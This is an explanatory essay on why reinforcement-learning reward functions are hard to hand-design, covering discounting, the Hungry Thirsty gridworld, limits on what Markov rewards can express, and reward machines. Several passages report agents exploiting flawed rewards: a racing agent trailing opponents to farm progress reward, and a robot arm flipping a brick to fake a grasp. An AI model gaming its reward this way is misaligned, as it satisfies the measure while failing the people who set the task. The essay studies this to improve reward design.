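# Why Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning Are Hard to Design by Hand

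## What a reward function is and what its designer must decide

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task without being shown the right moves. It acts, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and the video game Dota, race simulated cars and control robots. The numbers come from a rule called the reward function, which a person has usually written by hand. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, points out that even for balancing a pole on a moving cart, one of the oldest exercises in the field, somebody decided what counted as good and wrote code to compute it.

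The standard model, called a Markov decision process, divides time into steps. At each step the program, called the agent, is in some state. A state is a set of variables that describe the situation, such as a position on a grid or the angles of a robot's joints. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state, often partly at random. The reward function R(s, a, s′) takes the state, the action and the next state and returns one number. The agent's rule for picking actions, called a policy, assigns a probability to every action available in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything about the past that matters for what happens next.

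The agent does not try to make any single reward large. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks each later reward once more:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a run lasts three steps. Policy A earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and policy B earns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. With γ = 0.9, A's return is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 and B's is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0 = 0.68, so a learner that works properly will settle on A. With γ = 0.5, A's return drops to 0.25 and B's only to 0.6, and the learner will settle on B. The rewards are the same in both cases. (Where chance plays a part, the learner maximises the average return it can expect.)

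### The task, the task metric and the reward

People often use "the objective" to mean any of three different things. The task is what the designer wants the agent to do, usually described in one sentence and seldom completely, such as "get passengers across town safely and without fuss". The task metric is what the designer uses to judge the agent's behaviour after training, such as the distance a car drives per collision. The reward function gives the agent a number at each step of training.

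*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains how a performance metric relates to a reward function. A performance metric scores each policy, typically by averaging the scores of the runs that the policy produces, and so ranks policies from worst to best. A reward function also ranks policies, by their expected return. If the two rankings differ, even a flawless learning algorithm will find the policy that the reward function ranks highest, which may not be the best policy according to the metric.

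A metric can be a poor measure of the task even before anyone has written a reward. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is any time the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues list common criticisms of this figure, including that it ignores how difficult the traffic was and how bad the outcome would have been without the intervention. The figure can also get worse as collisions become rarer, because disengagements often prevent collisions. A nervous safety driver who takes over more often can therefore lower the miles per disengagement while raising the miles per collision.

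Mathewson's account of how Sony AI trained a program to race in the game Gran Turismo illustrates the gap between metric and reward. The team wanted the program to win, but they rewarded it for fast progress around the track and penalised it for leaving the course, hitting walls and losing traction. When an opponent was fast enough, the program learned to stay behind it and collect the progress reward without risking a crash. The team then added a separate reward for passing.

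The reward does not have to copy the task metric under the definition Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) give in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They call the metric a fitness function and apply it to the agent's whole history of learning and acting. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness across the environments of interest. In their experiments, the best rewards did not look like the fitness function.

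### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Those experiments introduced a small simulated world that researchers still use to study reward design. Singh and colleagues built it as a 6 × 6 grid in which the agent had one continuous run of 75,000 steps. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues divided the run into shorter runs of 200 steps and added a 4 × 4 version. This section uses their rules.

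Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the routes. The simulation picks the two corners at random for each new agent and then keeps them fixed. On every step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Drinking works only at the water, and eating works only at the food when the agent is not thirsty. A meal prevents hunger for only one step, and on each step the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The agent's state consists of its location, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. It does not include the number of steps left in the run.

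The task metric counts how many of the 200 steps the agent spends not hungry. Thirst affects the score only because a thirsty agent cannot eat. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty again, and walks back to drink.

How hard this is depends on which corners hold the food and the water. They are 3 to 9 steps apart on the 4 × 4 grid and 5 to 16 steps apart on the 6 × 6 grid. An agent that has just drunk has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of finishing a 3-step walk before thirst returns, but only about a 19% chance of finishing a 16-step one. When the food and water are far apart, most trips to the food fail, and the agent has to go back for water and try again.

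Booth and colleagues let the reward depend only on the two yes/no variables, which makes four possible situations. A reward function is then a list of four numbers in this order: [hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]. The table shows two examples.

| Situation | Task metric used directly as the reward | Best reward found by Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
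| Hungry only | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

In the short notation these are [0, 0, 1, 1] and [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. Under the second, a hungry agent loses 0.04 less per step when it is not thirsty, a small benefit from drinking that the metric does not include. The second also gives twice as much reward for being thirsty but fed as for being neither hungry nor thirsty. This is less strange than it looks because the thirsty but fed state is short. A thirsty agent cannot eat, so it is hungry again on the next step.

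A designer can easily write a bad list. If "hungry only" gives at least as much reward as each of the two situations in which the agent has eaten, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for the rest of the run.

The gridworld is a toy problem, but researchers still use it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested an aid for choosing between reward functions on a modified version, again using the count of not-hungry steps as the measure, because practitioners are known to struggle with this problem. Hungry Thirsty comes with a metric, so it tests only the step from metric to reward. It leaves out the difficulty of specifying the metric, which Booth and colleagues acknowledge is itself hard in many real applications.

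### The decisions

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) divides the work into choosing the outcomes that matter, selecting terms for the reward and fitting a weight to each term. O'Reilly's *Rewards*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists scale, magnitude, frequency and the potential for exploitation as the designer's considerations. Neither list is quite complete, because a few choices that determine what the agent learns do not seem to be about reward.

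The designer of a reward function must decide which events to reward. Even in Go, where the reward can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move, the designer must decide what counts as a win. Mathewson points out that Go's rule sets disagree in rare cases about who has won, so the developers of AlphaGo had to adopt one under which a computer can score any finished game. OpenAI's team had far more to decide for Dota. They rewarded a weighted sum of many signals from the game, and people who knew Dota well chose the signals and weights by judgement, then adjusted them a handful of times.

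The designer also needs variables to compute the reward from. In Hungry Thirsty, a reward function made up of four numbers does not take the agent's location as an input, so it cannot reward the agent for getting closer to the food, even though that might seem sensible.

The designer must next choose the size and sign of the rewards, whose effects depend on other choices, such as discounting. If a robot in a maze receives +1 for getting out and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its return is 1 whether it escapes in 10 steps or 1,000, so the return doesn't favor a faster escape. A discount factor of 0.99 fixes this by making the return about 0.91 for the quick escape and almost nothing for the slow one. Replacing the original reward with −1 per step also works, giving returns of −10 and −1,000. The designer must also decide how often to give rewards. A sparse reward comes only at rare events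 such as success, while a dense one comes at most steps.

The discount factor, γ, is formally part of the problem, but in practice people pick it to make learning manageable, so Booth and colleagues treat it as one more thing for the designer to choose. In Hungry Thirsty, a meal 16 steps away keeps 85% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only about 0.0015% at γ = 0.5, which leaves the agent almost no incentive to seek it. Knox and colleagues note that for tasks that divide into separate runs, the usual view is that the correct problem has no discounting, yet nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discount anyway because it helps the algorithms.

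The designer must also decide when a run ends and how much real time a step covers, though they may not think of step length as part of the reward. Suppose a simulated car gets +1 for arriving and −0.01 for each step on the road, without discounting, and the trip takes a minute. If a step lasts one second, the trip has 60 steps and a return of 0.4. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the trip has 600 steps and a return of −5. Now suppose a crash ends the run with no extra penalty. With one-second steps, the car should still drive to its destination, but with the shorter steps it should crash as soon as possible, because the penalties for completing the trip outweigh the reward for arriving.

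Research papers often leave out details about the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending a run or the length of a step. Knox and colleagues examined in depth 10 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found only one that described all four thoroughly. They had to write to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

### Sutton and Barto's advice

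In the 2018 edition of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the reward signal is for telling the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved," a passage Booth and colleagues quote. A chess program should be rewarded for winning. If it is also rewarded for capturing pieces, it may find ways to capture pieces and lose the game. Knox and colleagues observe that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give nearly the same advice in their standard textbook on artificial intelligence. They also note that Sutton and Barto think it is better to put a designer's hints about how to behave in the agent's starting policy or in its initial estimates of how much return each state will lead to.

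This is good advice, and for Hungry Thirsty it leads directly to [0, 0, 1, 1]. But it assumes that the designer can already measure what is wanted, and it helps little when the agent succeeds so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. Booth and colleagues report that practitioners seldom follow it, and they point out that Sutton and Barto's own textbook departs from it by rewarding an agent for how it behaves. To encourage one of their example agents to explore, Sutton and Barto replace the reward r with r + κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried a given move and κ sets the size of the bonus.

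Knox and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which states the problem, from extra reward that only helps an algorithm solve it, such as an exploration bonus. They do not object to tuning the extra reward by watching the agent, as long as the designer keeps it separate from the true reward. They worry about the far more common case in which a designer writes one formula for both purposes and can no longer tell which part of it describes the task.

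Designers usually arrive at that formula by writing a reward, training an agent on it, looking at the behaviour, then adjusting the reward and training again, a process Sutton and Barto also describe. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. Textbooks offer little other guidance. By Knox and colleagues' count, Sutton and Barto spend four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance metric is known in advance.

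## Which tasks a reward can express, and whether a general method exists

A procedure that could return a reward function for any task would spare designers trial and error, but it could only work if every task had a suitable reward function. People in the field usually assume that every task does. Richard Sutton wrote down this assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, in 2004. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

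### Three meanings of "task"

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learner, Bob, only through a reward function. Alice can define the task in one of three ways. She can name a set of acceptable policies, rank policies from best to worst (leaving some pairs unranked if she likes), or rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. By ranking trajectories, she could ask Bob to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, to get halfway within 20. Their analysis covers only deterministic policies, which always pick the same action in the same state.

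A reward function expresses a ranking if the returns from the start state follow the same order. To express a set of acceptable policies, it must give all of them the same expected return and every other policy a lower one. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser rule, under which the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each return is higher than that of every unacceptable policy.

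They prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. (A Markov reward depends only on the current step, as in the formula R(s, a, s′), and not on what happened earlier.)

### Two rooms and two buttons

The example behind the proof has two states, a left room and a right room, and two actions, pressing a red button or a green button. Both buttons are in each room. The agent presses one in the left room, moves to the right room whichever it pressed, presses one there, and the run ends. Its task is to press each colour once, in either order. The state identifies only the agent's current room.

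Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for pressing red and green in the left room, and *c* and *d* the rewards for pressing red and green in the right room. There are four policies:

| Left room | Right room | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | a + γd | Yes |
| Green | Red | b + γc | Yes |
| Red | Red | a + γc | No |
| Green | Green | b + γd | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger. The two totals are always equal, so no choice of the four numbers works. Abel and colleagues add that the same is true for any discount factor and any rule about where the actions lead.

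A designer could reply that this hardly matters. Setting a = d = 1 and b = c = 0 makes "red, then green" the best policy, and an agent that learns it does the job. That is true as long as nothing changes. But "green, then red" now earns 0, less than either of the unacceptable policies. If the red button in the left room breaks, the agent will press green twice, because that still earns γ, even though it could complete the task by pressing green and then red. (Adding the colour of the first press to the state would repair the example, at the cost of a larger state.)

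Some tasks can be expressed only under the looser rule. Suppose Alice accepts everything except pressing green twice. No reward can express this under the strict rule, because the totals match, so if three of the returns are equal, the fourth must be equal too. Under the looser rule, she can give a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green. The three acceptable policies then have returns of 1 + γ, 1 and γ, while pressing green twice has a return of 0.

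Another task that no Markov reward captures is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's location. The four acceptable policies are always north, always south, always east and always west. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is itself optimal, so an agent that zigzags would do just as well. For the same reason, no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

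To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the sets grew and as the policies in a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Random sets also look little like the tasks people give to machines, so the experiment doesn't show how often designers should expect the problem.

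### When a suitable reward exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another. This description of a goal leaves out the environment, which only determines which histories can occur.

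Four of their five conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

- The designer can compare any two gambles, though they may be indifferent between them.
- The preferences do not run in a circle.
- If the designer prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- If B ranks between A and C, there are some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

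Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function u, which assigns each history a number such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. The change in u at each step can then serve as the reward, but computing it may require the whole history.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Take any single step t and put it in front of two histories, A and B. The designer's preference between them may get weaker, but only by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone:

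u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1

Here t·A means step t followed by history A. Preferences have a Markov reward exactly when they meet all five conditions. The two-room task breaks the fifth condition because Alice prefers green in the right room after a red press in the left room, and red after a green press. The first press reverses her preference, whereas a nonnegative factor can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it.

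This theorem allows a different discount factor for each kind of step, but most designers use one for all steps. A goal must therefore meet stricter conditions than the theorem's to fit the usual setup.

Goals with a hard limit can break the condition about gambles with a common alternative C. Suppose a courier robot should make as many deliveries as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A makes 5 deliveries a day with 10 units, and plan B makes 8 with 12. B exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the robot flips a coin each morning and, if it lands heads, stays parked and uses no energy (alternative C). Plan A then averages 2.5 deliveries and 5 units a day, and plan B averages 4 deliveries and 6 units. Both are within the limit, so B is now better.

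Whether such cases refute the reward hypothesis depends on whether they count as proper goals. Bowling and colleagues set out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains one such condition, which is that goals whose values cannot be compared or put on a common scale must be excluded. The counterexamples remain a problem for designers either way, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the result about acceptable policies as a limit on which goals Markov rewards can express.

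### Several objectives, risk, and what the agent could have done

The two-room task is artificial, but Skalse and Abate found the same kind of limit in three classes of task that designers care about. Their strict definition requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, including policies that pick actions at random. They chose it because a learner seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also compare imperfect policies correctly. They acknowledge that the problem becomes trivial if the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, because the designer can then give a reward of 0 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other.

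Skalse and Abate's first class is tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward function. They prove that a single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action that scores 1 for safety and 0 for speed and an action that scores 0 for safety and 1 for speed. A designer who judges policies by their worst score will prefer an agent that flips a coin, since it averages 0.5 on both objectives. But under any single reward, the coin-flipper's return is the average of the returns for the two actions, so no single reward can rank it above both. The proof also shows that, except in degenerate cases such as objectives that always agree, a single reward cannot give one objective strict priority over another, count how many objectives reach a target, or maximise one objective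 subject to a minimum on another. Researchers disagree about how much a designer loses by combining objectives into one number anyway.

Risk aversion is also hard to express as a reward. A designer may prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curve to the payoff, such as a logarithm, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer cannot write a new reward whose return is the old return passed through such a curve. This is because two reward functions that put all trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only in scale and by a constant.

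Bowling and colleagues give a small example that explains why. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer cares enough about keeping the total steady, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so it has to remember which number that was.

The result on risk covers every trajectory one could write down, including those the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate point out that other curves can become possible if one counts only the trajectories that can occur. Their example is a tree-shaped environment where an agent that reaches the end of a branch stays there and earns nothing more. Only one route leads to each state, so the state determines what the agent has earned so far, and the designer can choose new rewards that give each branch any return. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because using it requires detailed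 knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to a different one.

The last class is called modal tasks, in which the agent's score depends on what it could do as well as on what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent never has to go back, so rewarding it for returning would not express the task. In any one environment, the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. No single reward does this in every environment, because the states that allow a return differ between environments. Such instructions are useful when a designer trains a robot in a simulator and then releases it in the real world. Telling the robot to avoid states from which it could quickly get into danger leaves some margin for errors in the simulator.

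These tasks may still be learnable. Other researchers have built special algorithms for many tasks with several objectives, for risk-sensitive tasks and for some modal ones. Skalse and Abate sketch a more general method for modal tasks but have not tested it.

### Computing a reward from a list of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues also show that if the environment has finitely many states and actions and Alice knows how it works, an algorithm can find a reward function for her task or correctly report that none exists. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the numbers that maximize a quantity while satisfying linear equations and inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows.

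1. Take each acceptable policy and change its action in one state. Do this for every state and every alternative action, and keep the resulting policies that are not acceptable. Abel and colleagues call these the fringe.
2. For every acceptable policy and every fringe policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less: ρ(s, a) = the sum over all steps t of γᵗ × the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t. The policy's expected return is then the sum of R(s, a) × ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. The ρ values are known and the rewards are not, so each return is a weighted sum of the unknowns.
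3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and require every fringe policy to have a return at least ε lower.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is greater than zero, these rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

(In practice the rewards also need an upper and a lower bound, since otherwise multiplying them all by ten would make ε ten times larger.)

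In the two-room task, the fringe is pressing red twice and pressing green twice. Step 3 requires a + γd = b + γc, so a − b = γ(c − d). Comparing "red, then green" with "green twice" gives ε ≤ a − b, and comparing it with "red twice" gives ε ≤ γ(d − c) = −(a − b). A number and its negative cannot both be positive, so ε is at most 0 and the algorithm finds no suitable reward.

The algorithm does not need to check most of the unacceptable policies. Changing one state's action at a time can turn any non-optimal policy into an optimal one without ever lowering the return. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, such a sequence of changes starting from an acceptable policy would have to enter the fringe, where every policy earns less than every acceptable one. That would lower the return, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A sequence from any unacceptable policy to the optimal one must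 therefore pass through the fringe before it reaches the acceptable set. The unacceptable policy earns no more than some fringe policy, and so less than every acceptable one.

The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the length of Alice's list, and similar programs handle rankings of policies and of trajectories. But Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem for rankings of policies becomes NP-hard if Alice must choose every reward from a fixed set of values, such as 0 and 1, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

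The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a reward design problem. In the puzzle, one must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each variable and each negation gets its own final state, where a reward of 1 means "true". Each clause, such as "x or y or z", becomes an action that leads to the three matching states with equal probability. This action must rank above an action that earns 0, so at least one of the three states must have a reward of 1. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and it no longer applies if the designer allows any number as a reward.

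### What the designer must already know

Practitioners would have a systematic method for designing rewards, and would be failing to use it, if they could list the acceptable policies, if they knew their environment completely and it was finite, and if it did not matter how quickly the agent learns.

Listing policies is hard even in Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld in which an agent must drink before it can eat. The 4 × 4 grid has 16 locations, and there are four combinations of hunger and thirst, which gives 64 states. With six actions in each state, there are 6⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁴⁹, deterministic policies. To list even one good policy, a designer must write down the right action for all 64 states, which means already solving the task the agent was supposed to learn. The linear program would then be small, because the fringe would contain at most 64 × 5 = 320 policies, but the listed policy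 would be useless if the food and water moved to other corners.

An experiment by Abel and colleagues has this problem too. On a 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways, they listed two very cautious policies as acceptable and computed a reward from them. A standard learning algorithm found one of the two policies much faster with this reward than with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The researchers say this is to be expected, given how much knowledge the list contains. The usual reward also led the agent to slightly different policies, which they do not consider worse.

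Bowling and colleagues' theorem leads to a different procedure, which uses the designer's preferences and needs neither a list of policies nor a model of the environment. The designer ranks every single step and every step done twice in a row, then gives the odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst of these would be as good as each one. These odds give the utilities. The reward for a step is its utility, and its discount factor follows from the utility of doing it twice. For example, if a step has a utility of 1 and doing it twice has a utility of 1.9, the discount factor is 0.9.

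Bowling and colleagues show that this takes little computation, but it takes a great deal of judgement. Hungry Thirsty has 64 × 6 = 384 state-action pairs, so the designer would have to rank about 770 items, including a single step north from a certain cell while hungry but not thirsty. People care about being fed but have no clear opinion about such a step. The ranking must also satisfy all five conditions, or the resulting reward will not match the designer's preferences over whole runs.

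People mostly use reinforcement learning when they lack complete knowledge of the environment, so it is odd to assume they have it. A designer who knows all the transition probabilities can often compute good behaviour directly. Many environments also have infinitely many states. For example, a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so nobody can write down a separate unknown reward for each state.

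Uncertainty about the environment is a bigger problem because a reward that works in one environment may not work in another. Abel and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the task is expressible in each environment separately. In their example, the agent starts at random in state 1 or state 2 and should take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In environment X, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so an agent that behaves correctly ends up in state 1 and stays there. The designer can teach this behaviour with a reward of +1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. In environment Y, the meanings are swapped, so an agent that behaves correctly ends up in state 2, and the designer needs a reward of −1 in state 1 and +1 in state 2.

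This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If rewards can also depend on actions, a reward of 1 for the right action in each state works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they do not give one. Skalse and Abate's result on modal tasks covers such rewards. If the designer has a finite list of candidate environments, the linear program can combine the constraints from all of them and find a common reward if one exists.

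Even a small change in a probability can make a reward fail. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with two routes to a goal. The bumpy route always reaches the goal, but only after passing through one bad state, such as a collision with a table. On the slippery route, the agent has probability p of slipping into a bad state and staying there forever; otherwise it reaches the goal without entering a bad state. The designer wants the highest chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. The bumpy route always enters one, so the slippery route is better for every p below 1.

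Suppose the designer pays +1 at the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. The bumpy route returns 0.8 − r. Being stuck forever costs r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r, so the slippery route returns 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. The slippery route wins if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p, which gives the following penalties:

| Chance of slipping | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | more than 0.16 |
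| 0.15 | more than 0.48 |
| 0.19 | more than 3.04 |
| 0.20 or higher | no penalty works |

At a 30% chance of slipping, the agent takes the slippery route only if the designer rewards it by at least a certain amount for collisions, which would cause trouble elsewhere. The penalty fails because it adds up over every step in a bad state, while the designer cares only whether the agent enters a bad state at all. Rewarding the agent directly for choosing the slippery route would work at any chance of slipping, but the designer would have to know the route in advance.

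Littman and colleagues propose writing the task in a formal logic instead, as "no bad state until the goal". A program combines the formula with the environment and records whether a bad state has occurred, so the same formula works for every p. Each requirement in their logic has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. Without this expiration, an agent told to stay safe forever would have to distinguish an action that is safe with probability 1 from one that is almost as safe, and no fixed number of trials is enough to do so.

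The remaining difficulty is that agents may learn slowly even from a reward that expresses the task. Abel and colleagues explicitly leave out learning speed and ask only whether the returns rank the policies correctly. Their linear program maximises the gap in return between acceptable and fringe policies, but this does not guarantee that an untrained agent will find useful rewards early. In Hungry Thirsty, the reward [0, 0, 1, 1] expresses the task exactly, yet Singh and colleagues' learning agents spent more time fed under a different reward.

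*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) treats speed of learning as part of the design problem. In its framework, a "teacher" program searches for a new reward that is informative for the learner and nonzero in only a few places. The learner's best policies under the new reward must also be among the best under the original reward. The teacher therefore needs an original reward that already specifies the task correctly, and it computes the optimal policies for that reward before designing the new one.

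## How the reward depends on the state representation

The theorems about which tasks a reward can express apply to a fixed set of states, but in practice the designer also chooses the variables that make up a state. If a cleaning robot's state contains only its position and battery level, no formula based on that state can reward it for leaving the floor clean.

The reward function and the learner may also use different variables. In a simulator, the reward can depend on the exact position of every object while the learner's input, usually called the observation, is only a camera image. Training can therefore fail because either the reward function or the learner lacks a variable it needs.

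### Adding memory to the state

No Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" when the state is only a grid position, because the position does not show which way the agent has been moving. The problem disappears if the state also includes the agent's previous move. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for any first move and for each later move that repeats the one before, and 0 for every turn. (A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is but still counts as a move.) With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that never turns has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that turns once, on its third move, loses 0.81 and cannot make it up, because no move has a reward above 1. The agent can still choose its first direction at random, but after that each state it reaches has only one best action, so zigzagging no longer has as high a return as going straight.

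The learner also needs the extra variable. If the reward function had access to the previous move but the learner did not, the same step from the same cell would earn 1 on some visits and 0 on others, and nothing in the learner's observations would explain the difference.

Remembering the previous move makes the problem larger. A 10 × 10 grid has 100 positions, but 400 combinations of position and previous move, plus the starting state. A designer who didn't want to decide what the agent should remember could let the reward depend on the whole history, but Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly as runs get longer. With four moves to choose from, a run of 200 steps has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, although the same-direction task requires the agent to remember only the previous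 move.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a general way to add a small amount of memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, refine an idea that they first proposed in 2018. The machine is a finite-state machine, which means a fixed list of stages with rules for moving between them. To build one, the designer supplies:

- a finite set of machine states, including a starting state and usually one or more final states;
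- a labelling function, which looks at each step (s, a, s′) and reports which events have just happened, such as "reached the coffee";
- a transition rule, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the reported events;
- a reward rule, which can pay differently in different machine states.

Their running example is an errand in an office building. The agent must pick up coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any of the decorations, which break. The machine has two states besides the final one:

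| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office, breaking nothing | End | 1 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0.

Suppose the building is a corridor of five cells, with the office in cell 1, the coffee in cell 5 and the agent in cell 3. The agent walks right through cell 4 to cell 5, where the machine switches to "has coffee". It then walks left through cells 4, 3 and 2 and earns a reward of 1 on reaching cell 1. The trip takes six steps, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The agent passes through cell 4 twice and must go right the first time and left the second, so a fixed rule for choosing its moves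 needs both the cell number and the machine state. If the designer had given a reward of 1 just for reaching the office, the agent would have walked two steps left and arrived without coffee, for a return of 0.9.

A reward machine with a single state is an ordinary Markov reward. The same-direction task needs five states, one for "no move yet" and one for each direction. Pressing each coloured button once needs three states before the run ends: nothing pressed, red pressed and green pressed.

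A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it cannot count without limit. It needs only four states to check whether the agent has visited a room three times, but no number of states lets it check whether the agent has visited two rooms equally often if runs can be arbitrarily long. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can tell two histories apart only if a regular expression, a standard notation for patterns in sequences, can do so too. A task that requires other distinctions needs external memory.

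A reward machine enlarges the state space. The learner must find a good action for every pair of environment state and machine state, so the corridor's 5 cells become 10 states. If the agent must fetch both coffee and mail, in either order, the machine needs four states: neither, coffee only, mail only and both. With ten items to fetch in any order, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and a building with 100 cells becomes a problem with 102,400 states. A simple learning algorithm learns about each state separately, so what it learns about reaching the office with coffee doesn't help it reach the office with mail.

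Toro Icarte and colleagues partly offset this drawback by giving the learner access to the machine. They argue that since somebody has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. After each real step, their method works out what the machine would have done from each of its other states and gives the learner those imagined experiences too. If the agent wanders into the office before it has found the coffee, it learns that this earned nothing, and also how to reach the office once it has coffee. For small problems, in which the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, they prove that this method still finds an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state often enough.

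One method learns a separate skill for each move between states of a reward machine, such as "get the coffee". It can learn quickly but may settle on a worse policy, because the agent learns to go to the nearest coffee machine even if a more distant one would make the whole errand shorter.

A reward machine also depends on its labelling function. On a grid, "reached the coffee" means the agent is in a certain cell. For a physical robot, somebody has to decide which sensor readings count as reaching the coffee.

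### Measurements that stand in for the outcome

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, so they added a smaller reward for grasping the first brick. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, since it could only get there if the arm was holding it.

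One version of this reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues do not say which point it was. A point near one face would explain the result, because turning the brick over can raise that face while the brick stays on the table.

Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point would stop this trick, since that point rises only if the whole brick does. But height would still be a stand-in for a useful grasp. In another failed version, the arm learned from the rewards for reaching and grasping to hold the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. To rule that out, the reward would need other variables, such as the angle of the brick in the gripper.

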